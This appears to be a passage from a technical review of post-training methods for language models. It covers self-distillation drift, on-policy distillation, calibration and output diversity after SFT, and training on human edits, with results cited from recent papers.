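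A model may not stay close to the original during a long RL run. DeepSeek's RL objective penalizes moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps because thousands of steps can take a model far from where it began. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, compared with 58.6% for the base model, although it improved on most of the knowledge tests that DeepSeek ran on both. A student that copies such a teacher also copies its drift from the original model. The general data in R1's dataset may be needed for this reason.

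### Drift from a finite sample

Even a model trained on its own unfiltered outputs does not stay exactly where it is. It would if the developer could train on infinitely many samples, because the average gradient of the log-probability is zero when the samples come from the model itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

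The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change. But a real batch is finite, so the proportions of outputs in it rarely match the model's probabilities.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and one parameter sets the log-odds of A. For a batch of ten outputs, the gradient of their average log-probability is the share of A in the batch minus 0.6. It is zero only if exactly six of the ten outputs are A, which happens 25% of the time. If seven are A, the gradient is 0.1, and a step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of A to about 62%, purely because of chance in sampling. Repeated passes over the same ten outputs raise it to 70%, the share of A in the batch.

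Long outputs make this worse in one respect. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens will almost never occur twice, so no dataset can reflect the true probability of each trace. The loss can always fall further if the model memorises the traces it was given, including their accidental word choices. More data limits the drift. A lower learning rate and fewer passes do too, but they also limit how much the student learns from the teacher.

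The effect matters most when a developer continues training an existing model, as the MintAct team did with one gentle pass, because any accidental change moves the model away from a state that already works. A student that restarts from the base model has to change a lot anyway. Its drift appears late in training, once it has learned what the outputs have in common and the remaining loss comes mostly from their incidental details.

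### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, the main rival to training on kept outputs, removes this source of drift. The student writes an output, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, give the loss in its common form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]$$

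Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $h$ is the prompt plus whatever the student has written so far. In practice, each token $y_t$ that the student writes gets a score:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid h_t)$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student and teacher are identical, every token the student writes scores zero, so even an unrepresentative batch does not change the student.

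On-policy distillation also trains the student on its own mistakes. Suppose a student working out 17 × 6 writes that 7 × 6 is 32. If the student gave "32" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token scores −3.4, while the correct tokens before it score close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed output the same negative weight. SFT on kept outputs would show the student correct multiplications but seldom what to do after writing 32. In on-policy distillation, the teacher also scores what the student writes next, so it can favour a continuation that goes back and checks.

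A student model can make large gains by learning from a teacher that is the same model with further RL training. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way. After 100 rounds, its accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. The student solved problems more reliably, but the researchers found no problem it could solve that the original model could not also solve given enough attempts.

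*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, a method that trains a model without a separate teacher. After an attempt, SDPO shows the current model extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution from the same batch, and uses the model's revised probabilities to score the original attempt. In one example, Qwen3-8B writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, then receives feedback that $n$ should be left out. Given that feedback, the model lowers the probability of a few tokens in the attempt and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

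On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached 70.2% on average against 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO. On LiveCodeBench it reached 48.8% against 41.2%, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated outputs. GRPO scored higher in some comparisons, including on biology questions after five hours of training. SDPO's teacher changes whenever the student does, so the researchers had to slow the teacher's changes to keep training stable, for example by averaging its parameters over recent versions of the student.

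Grading an output is much faster than writing one, because the teacher reads all the tokens in parallel. Hübotter and colleagues also save memory by comparing only the 100 or so most probable tokens at each position. The bigger difficulties are that the student has to write new outputs throughout training and the teacher has to stay available to grade them. A stored dataset can train several students, as R1's did, and a developer can search it for cheats or odd habits before training begins. On-policy distillation doesn't allow that search, because the student writes its outputs during training.

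### Which method prepares a model better for more RL

Scores straight after distillation can be a poor guide to how a model will respond to further training. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared the same student in different ways and then gave every version the same RL. One version trained by SFT on verified outputs from a larger, RL-trained teacher. Another used on-policy distillation from that teacher, and a third went straight to RL. The researchers did this with the text model Qwen3-8B and with a related model for images and text. The table gives average scores over eight text benchmarks and twenty image benchmarks:

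| Preparation | Text, before RL | Text, after RL | Images, before RL | Images, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| SFT on verified outputs | 37.8 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

In the text experiment, the student trained with SFT scored highest before RL but lowest after it, below even the student that had no preparation. In the image experiment, SFT immediately lowered the model's score by almost 6 points. RL then raised it by more than 8, but the model still finished slightly below the one that had no preparation.

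Dong and colleagues hypothesize that SFT made the student overconfident, leaving RL fewer alternatives to choose between. After SFT, the text model chose the teacher's most probable token slightly more often than the on-policy student did, but its probabilities for the alternatives were no closer to the teacher's than before any training. The explanation rests on measurements made before RL.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of how it was graded. The image student always received the teacher's full probabilities, but trained on text written by either itself or the teacher. Student-written text led to better results before and after RL, with both versions of the loss they tried. After RL, it led by 1.1 points with one version and 5.7 with the other. Some of SFT's disadvantage therefore comes from training on text that the student would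 not have written.

The results transfer only partly to a final supervised stage like R1's. Dong and colleagues used a teacher that was larger than the student and had not been developed from it, and their student could already answer many of the questions. R1's student was a raw base model that had to learn long reasoning, and Dev3 then improved in its second RL run. Still, a developer who plans more RL would be unwise to choose between the two methods by their scores before that RL.

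### When the teacher favours bad outputs

On-policy distillation has a distinct failure mode in which the student's outputs are overlong and repetitive. Cui and colleagues reproduced a case in which Qwen3-4B taught a smaller base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The student's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its outputs hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's outputs hit the limit only 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

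The cause was the teacher's grading. Before any training, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's outputs by the teacher's score. With the 1.5-billion-parameter pair that had worked well, the highest-scoring outputs were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B, they were long, repetitive, and almost all wrong. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar bias.

A plausible mechanism is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a student has written the same line ten times, a teacher assigns high probability to an eleventh, even though it would seldom have started the loop. A weak student's attempts at real reasoning contain many tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. If most tokens score below zero, training lowers the probability of the repetitive text least, so its share of the outputs grows.

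The usual training curves did not reveal the failure, because the loss fell as smoothly in the failed run as in the successful one. The student was getting better at producing outputs to which the teacher assigned high probability. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, with the teacher's probabilities as the flawed reward. Those probabilities are not checked against anything outside the teacher, so wrong outputs can score highly. Rejection sampling with a reference answer would have discarded nearly all of these outputs.

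Two changes reduced the damage. Excluding outputs that hit the length limit from the loss raised average accuracy over four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the outputs still contributed to training. The same change added just half a point with the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Starting from a student that had already been through SFT worked better, raising accuracy to 16.4%. That student rarely produced endless repetition, so the teacher had little of it to reward. These experiments cover only small models and mathematics, but they suggest that supervised training is useful even to developers who prefer on-policy distillation, because it makes the student's first attempts good enough for the teacher to grade usefully.

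## Effects on calibration and variety of answers

The final supervised stage may make the model more confident than its accuracy justifies, and it may reduce the variety of the model's answers to the same prompt. Benchmarks that score one answer per question, like most of those DeepSeek reported for R1, can miss both harms. Either would count against the second half of the fourth premise, that copying accepted outputs harms nothing else. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats both as forms of miscalibration, the first between confidence and accuracy and the second between the spread of outputs and the range of good answers.

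### Two measures of confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers by confidence, divide them into bins, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

Here $B_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose half of a model's answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, while the other half have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 50%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.125.

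A second metric, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

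### Training a model on its successes alone

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every question in some field, and a developer trains it only on its correct outputs. The loss is lowest when the model gives those outputs a probability of 100%, and it can reach this by memorising them. It has not memorised answers to new questions, but it may still put nearly all the probability on one answer. If it is still right 60% of the time, its calibration error is about |0.60 − 1.00|, or 0.40.

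The effect on calibration depends on whether confidence carries over to new questions more readily than ability does. If the kept outputs also teach the model a better method, its accuracy rises too, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks. According to Hu and colleagues, training only on correct answers forces a model to guess when it doesn't know, but teaching it to say "I don't know" can make it withhold things it does know.

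### An experiment with the opposite result

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that supervised training after RL improved calibration. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already trained with GRPO, and trained separate copies of it with SFT, further GRPO, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. All three methods used the same examples from seven benchmarks.

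For the four benchmarks with a fixed set of labels, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen label. For open-ended answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
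| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The change is clear on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Before SFT, the model's average confidence was close to 100% in every tenth of its answers except the least confident. But in the second-least confident tenth, only 64.5% of the answers were right. After SFT, the corresponding tenth had an average confidence of 75.5% and an accuracy of 75.2%.

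Better calibration made confidence scores more useful for choosing when to look up documents. In a test on trivia questions, each model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The original model did so for 25% to 31% of questions at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, because so few of its confidence scores fell in that range. With a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model looked up documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have had from doing so for every question.

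Xie and colleagues found that, on average, DPO lowered AUROC and GRPO left it almost unchanged. Both methods slightly lowered the calibration error, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. They write that both methods made confidence less reliable, but it is fairer to say that neither repaired the overconfidence the model already had.

### Why SFT helped here

Much of this result comes from the choice of training data. For the four benchmarks with fixed labels, the researchers trained the model on the original labels, not on its own correct outputs. For grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia, they did use self-distillation, training the model on its own outputs that reached an accepted answer. But they also trained it to judge a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs, so the training included "No" answers as well as "Yes" answers. The training questions came from the same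 benchmarks as the test questions.

A dataset of correct outputs alone leaves out these wrong outputs, so any example that asks whether an output is correct ends in "Yes". The model can then minimise the loss by always saying "Yes", and its confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The experiment did not include a run on correct outputs alone, so it does not show that such data calibrates a model.

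The training method also mattered, since GRPO used the same examples and did much less for calibration. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right and says "Yes" with probability $c$. If a correct judgement earns a reward of 1, its expected reward is

$$0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$$

which is highest at $c = 1$. The supervised loss on the same judgements is $-0.6\log c - 0.4\log(1-c)$, which is lowest at $c = 0.6$. A yes-or-no reward therefore favours certainty whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. The trivia results fit this well. After GRPO, a group of answers with 44% accuracy had an average confidence of about 1%, and the next group, with 67% accuracy, had 96%.

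Xie and colleagues argue more generally that SFT should produce a calibrated model if the training data is representative of the task, because SFT fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in that data. Rejection sampling makes the data unrepresentative because it leaves out many of the questions the model gets wrong.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 99% on each of 100 questions, but that answer is right for only 60 of them. If the developer draws four outputs per question, those 60 questions supply about 238 correct outputs on average. The other 40 supply fewer than two, even if all the remaining probability is on the right answer. More than 99% of the kept outputs therefore match the model's top answer, so the data supports a confidence of 99% in that answer, whereas training on the true label for every question would support 60%.

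Keeping the same number of correct outputs for every question would restore the 60-to-40 split, but the developer would need to sample each of the 40 hard questions about 100 times to find one correct output. This also cannot teach the model to judge whether its answers are correct, because the training data would still contain only correct ones.

The matching argument also assumes that the model fits the general pattern rather than the individual examples. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a simple linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, continued training pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. The paper suggests that something similar happens to large reasoning models during SFT, which would make repeated passes over a small dataset risky for calibration.

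Broader evidence does not show that SFT consistently improves calibration. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning worsened calibration in 112 of 216 configurations and improved it in 104. The scores shifted for reasons unrelated to output quality, such as a question's similarity to the training data. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models, but instruction tuning can include both SFT and preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

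### Self-distillation for accuracy

Xie and colleagues used self-distillation to protect accuracy rather than to improve calibration. Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered this to 83.1%, whereas fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. They attribute the drop to the difference between the dataset's style of reasoning and the model's own. This agrees with the work on forgetting, where training did less damage when the data was close to what the model already wrote.

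### Learning confidence from wrong outputs

A developer can use wrong outputs to train a model's confidence without training it to repeat the mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes CalibSFT, in which every output ends with a statement of confidence. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\bigl[\ell_{\text{reasoning and answer}}\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\bigl[\ell_{\text{confidence}}\bigr]$$

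Each $\ell$ is the average loss over the tokens named, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the parts. The model learns reasoning and answers only from correct outputs, but it learns what confidence to state from all outputs, with lower confidence targets for the wrong ones. Rejection sampling has already produced the wrong outputs, so including them takes little extra work.

Another approach needs no labels. When a model judges whether its answer is correct, the probability it assigns to "True" usually predicts correctness better than the confidence it states in words. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trains the stated confidence to follow that probability, which cut calibration error by 56% to 78% in four small models. But the training signal still comes from the model, so it could remain highly confident in a misconception that it judges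 to be true.

### Correct traces that leave out the doubt

A reasoning model also expresses uncertainty in its traces, with words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested whether these remarks help a model reach the right answer. They cut off failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models, added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, although the sentence gave no hint of what had gone wrong. When the models continued without the sentence, they recovered fewer attempts, and almost none when the cut came near the end.

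Most such doubts are false alarms. When four reasoning models corrected themselves without any visible error, only about 24% of the corrections were in traces that had gone wrong. A written doubt can still help, because it can influence the rest of the trace.

A correctness check does not protect this habit. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the same lead researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of 800 of its own correct traces. The model wrote one set unaided and the other with a correct solution in the prompt. Percentage accuracy on four sets of competition problems was:

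| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Correct traces, written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Correct traces, written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

In a related test on 100 hard problems, the model used words of doubt about 180 times per trace without the solution and 9 times with it. A student model trained on traces written with the solution learns to write as if it already knew the answer.

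Ordinary rejection sampling collects the unaided traces, and training on them changed little. The danger comes from shortcuts developers might take to fill a dataset, such as giving the model the answer as a hint on problems it fails, as STaR did. Filters against overthinking, which the Seed1.5-VL and Step 3.5 Flash teams used, could cause the same problem if they remove useful doubts along with repetition. Neither of these papers tests such a filter.

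The solution-guided traces were also about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so the two sets differed in more than expressions of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs* made a cleaner comparison by having five models solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then training each on 800 of its own correct traces. All five got worse on AIME 2024. The score of a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, a drop of 11 problems out of 30, though the smaller drops in other models could be partly chance on so short a benchmark.

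The results also give reason for caution about SDPO, the self-grading method that beat GRPO on science questions. Kim and colleagues found that on varied mathematics problems, SDPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% when the model graded its attempts with the full solution in view, while GRPO raised the score slightly. They suggest that doubt matters less when the test resembles the training data. The chemistry questions on which SDPO did well fall into six types, and the programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation.

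Letting the teacher change with the student made the loss worse. As the student grew more confident, so did the teacher, which then trained the student to be even more confident. A developer who repeats the final supervised stage could check for a similar loop by counting expressions of doubt in the outputs kept from each round.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, an open family of models with published training data. They drew 16 outputs per prompt from 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to story writing. To compare meanings, they converted each output into a vector $e_i$, an embedding that places texts with similar meanings close together. The variety of $K$ outputs is the average distance between pairs:

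$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A score of zero means all the outputs have essentially the same meaning. The researchers removed reasoning traces first, so the results concern only the final answers.

The Think line of models reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL. Six other models went straight from the base model to RL. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety:

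| Line of models | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think line's supervised data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both trained with RL. This resembles a final supervised stage in that a base model learned from the outputs of RL-trained models. But it was not self-distillation, because those models came from other developers.

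SFT can also increase variety. The Instruct line started from the Think model right after its SFT stage, then went through a second round of SFT on data from several sources, including three generations of GPT models. This second round recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed, so the 38% loss in the table is what remained after that recovery. Later stages reduced the Instruct line's variety to about the same level as Think's.

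The 93% figure for RL alone is less impressive than it looks, because RL had improved these models much less than training had improved Think. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An RL run long enough to produce a strong teacher might remove far more variety.

Karouzos and colleagues compare each model with the base model, not with the teachers that generated its training data. If DeepSeek-R1 already gives nearly the same answer every time, a student that copies it perfectly will too, and SFT will have passed on the lack of variety without adding to it. Filtering by correctness cannot restore variety the teacher has lost. A developer would have to compare the student with its RL teacher on the same prompts to find the harm done by the final stage.

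### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives

Some of the lost variety is no loss to users. A base model that gets about 7 of 16 answers wrong produces varied outputs partly because its mistakes vary. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct outputs only, for six tasks with checkable answers. The part of the drop that remained is real narrowing:

| Task | Share of the drop that is real narrowing |
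|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

A real loss of variety makes drawing several answers less useful. On GSM8K, taking the majority of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference arises because Think had few errors left to correct, but voting also helped two equally accurate models by different amounts. Each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, and voting added 15 points for one and 7 for the other. The model that gained 15 points had twice the variety among its correct answers. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%).

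Variety matters differently when there is no single right answer. In story writing, both lines lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet a judging model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This probably benefits someone reading one story, but may not benefit someone who asks for ten ideas. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78%. The measure doesn't show which views disappeared, but contested topics have no answer key that would justify removing them.

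The narrowing is easy to overlook because the wording can become more varied as the meanings converge. In story writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell by more than half. Turning off the model's reasoning restored almost none of the lost variety and made its answers less accurate.

### Averaging checkpoints

Dang and colleagues recovered much of the lost variety by averaging two sets of parameters from the same training run. If $w_0$ is an early checkpoint from SFT and $w_t$ a late one, the new model is

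$$w = \delta\,w_0 + (1-\delta)\,w_t$$

The early checkpoint gives more varied answers, and the late one is more accurate on a single attempt. Averaging the two, usually with equal weight ($\delta = 1/2$), produced a model that matched or beat the late checkpoint's accuracy and had a higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

Pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises, because pass@k depends on how success is spread across problems. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, but its pass@10 is 50%. Longer SFT moved the models towards the second pattern, and averaging moved them back.

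Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 or 2 billion parameters and ten passes over the training data. On competition problems, the averaged 2-billion-parameter model scored 5% to 7% higher than the late checkpoint when the researchers drew many answers and selected one. It was also a better starting point for further RL. In a test closer to the final supervised stage, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on long outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Pass@k rose more slowly in this test instead of falling, and averaging still helped. DeepSeek trained R1 for two to three passes, so the benefit might be smaller for R1.

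Averaging does not increase the compute needed to run the model, but the developer has to save early checkpoints and test which ones to combine. It also moves the model back towards an earlier state, so the developer would need to check that restoring variety does not also bring back old faults, such as mixing languages.

### Remedies that cost accuracy or diversity of data

Stopping SFT early keeps more variety, but Dang and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy on single attempts. They also doubt that RL can restore the lost variety afterwards. In a simplified problem with several equally good strategies, they proved that basic RL algorithms drift towards one of them by chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this drift, but never makes the model use the strategies more evenly than it did at the start. Olmo 3's Think line regained a little variety during RL,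 so the proof does not settle what happens in full-scale training.

Raising the sampling temperature has a similar drawback. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world. The paper also reports that, across 14 models, many valid continuations rank far down the list of probable tokens, mixed with invalid ones. A higher temperature makes both more likely. Cutting off the improbable tokens removes the invalid ones but also some valid ones, and these losses compound over a long output. If a cutoff discards a fifth of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 11% remain reachable.

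Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same tradeoff in instruction tuning, which made models' outputs less random but lowered the probability the models gave to human-written text. They proved that a procedure could correct the randomness without that loss, given a second model that accurately predicts how random the continuation of any text will be, but they consider the procedure impractical.

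Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing supervised data from several differently trained models when variety matters. A developer who does this instead of training on a single RL model's outputs loses some of the benefit of self-distillation, because text from other models can cause more forgetting. Broader data may also only delay the loss of variety. The Instruct line's supervised data came from more sources than the Think line's, but after DPO and RL, Instruct kept slightly less of the base model's variety.

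## When human edits help and when they do not

People can repair flawed outputs that a filter could only remove, and they may fix faults that checkers miss. DeepSeek had annotators rewrite part of R1's training data. Companies whose products draft emails, code or medical notes also get free corrections whenever a user fixes a draft. In several experiments, however, models learned more from text written by a model than from text that people had written or corrected.

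### Four jobs for people

| Job | What the person does | Whose words the student trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Picks the best of several outputs | The teacher's |
| Verifying | Accepts or rejects an output | The teacher's |
| Correcting | Changes the parts that are wrong | Mostly the teacher's, with some of the editor's |
| Rewriting | Changes the style and keeps the content | The editor's, or those of a model that imitates the editor |

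A person who chooses or verifies outputs acts as a checker, so the teacher still wrote every word in the dataset. Correcting and rewriting add words that the teacher might almost never have produced, and those words cause many of the problems with edits.

### What people did for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used human rewriting for R1's warm-up data, not for the 800,000 samples of the final supervised stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then prompted a language model with these before-and-after pairs as examples to rewrite more traces the same way, and people checked the results. As a result, R1 often writes "I" while solving a problem, whereas R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person.

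The edits were meant to make the reasoning readable, and DeepSeek says this was mainly for product reasons, because users find a trace more engaging when it resembles a person thinking. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects its engineers' choices, not human-like intelligence. It acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human habits of thought would limit.

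For the final dataset, annotators verified the general outputs for which DeepSeek-V3 had written a chain of thought. V3 was instructed to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and to begin by considering who the user is and what they need. DeepSeek reports that these chains of thought helped the model interpret requests more precisely, for example by drawing attention to a required format, but it gives no figures for the effect.

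### Training on the edited text

The simplest way to use an edit is to run SFT on the corrected version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B drafted summaries and emails, and a larger model edited them to suit a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points" and "brief". Some of these users fixed everything they disliked, while others acted on only some of their preferences each time.

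After training, the model drafted 200 new texts, and the researchers measured how much a thorough user still had to change. The table gives the number of edits per word of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, complete edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
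| DPO, preferring the edit to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT reduced the editing that summaries needed by almost half when the training edits were complete, but barely helped when they were partial. A partly edited text still contains much of what the user dislikes, so it is a poor example to copy. It is still better than the draft, though, and DPO can use that comparison. Combining SFT and DPO worked best for summaries but failed on partly edited emails. The result for SFT on partly edited summaries varied a lot between runs and looked somewhat better when a different model played the user at test time. Real users would also be less consistent than a model working from a list.

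An older paper, *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), used corrections that doctors and scribes had made on the job to AI-written notes of conversations with patients. One draft note read "chest pain" for a patient who had said there was none, and the corrected note read "Denies chest pain." The researchers trained T5 models, which are tiny by current standards, on 1,279 such examples.

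Plain SFT on the corrected notes made the model worse at its original summarization data, where its score for word overlap with reference notes fell from 36.07 to 34.27. Mixing in examples from the original data brought this back to 35.55 and raised the score on the new notes from 57.77 to 59.57. The best version also penalised the words that editors had deleted or replaced, using this loss for each one:

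$$-\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\bigr)$$

The penalty is large when the model gives a rejected word a high probability. If an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the penalty applies to "takes", "one" and "daily", but not to "patient" and "aspirin". With this penalty applied to both the new and old data, scores rose to 60.43 on the new notes and 36.26 on the old ones.

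These scores compare different ways of using edits, so they don't show whether using edits is better than not using them. Yao and colleagues left out the original model's score on the new notes because the references were edited versions of its own drafts, which would have inflated its score. However, GPT-4 ranked a model trained with the penalty above the original.

*RLHF-V* (2023) applies a similar idea to image descriptions. Annotators corrected only the passages that did not match the picture, making an average of 2.65 corrections per response. The paper argues that keeping the rest of the text the same shows the model exactly what to change, without irrelevant differences in phrasing.

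### Training a checker or an editor on the edits

A model can also learn from edits how to judge or revise text, so a modest number of edits can influence a much larger dataset. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They trained a reward model to score writing quality, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and rewrite weak passages in a draft.

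For each of 100 new drafts, an editing model wrote 20 revisions and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the options, with 1 as the top rank. The average rank was 2.26 for the original drafts, 2.09 for a randomly chosen revision and 1.58 for the reward model's choice. Most of the improvement came from selection, even though the researchers had already removed revisions that scored below the draft. This is rejection sampling for a task without an answer key, using a reward model trained on the edits to check the outputs.

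That checker agreed with the writers' preferences only 66% of the time, but general-purpose judges can be much worse. On a benchmark of writing comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better text 40.9% of the time, below chance, while a small reward model trained on the edits picked it 74.3% of the time. Human editors still do better than automated ones. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, writers ranked text edited by other writers highest, text edited by a language model second and unedited text last.

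Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, built a larger system at NVIDIA for general requests. Annotators wrote feedback on responses from many models, and a separate group edited the responses to follow that feedback, producing 14,461 edited examples. In the early batches, editors often ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These bad edits tended to shorten the response, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it.

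SFT on the good edits unexpectedly led the editing model to return the draft unchanged about 30% of the time, even when given feedback on clear faults. The researchers suspect that the model learned this shortcut because human editors keep most of a draft, so copying it predicts most of the tokens correctly. A round of RL that favoured good edits over bad or missing ones solved the problem.

The complete system raised the score of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 85.0 to 87.0. This gain is not much larger than the margin of error. It raised the score of a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 62.4 to 74.8. An editing model that worked without feedback lowered Nemotron's score slightly, to 84.5.

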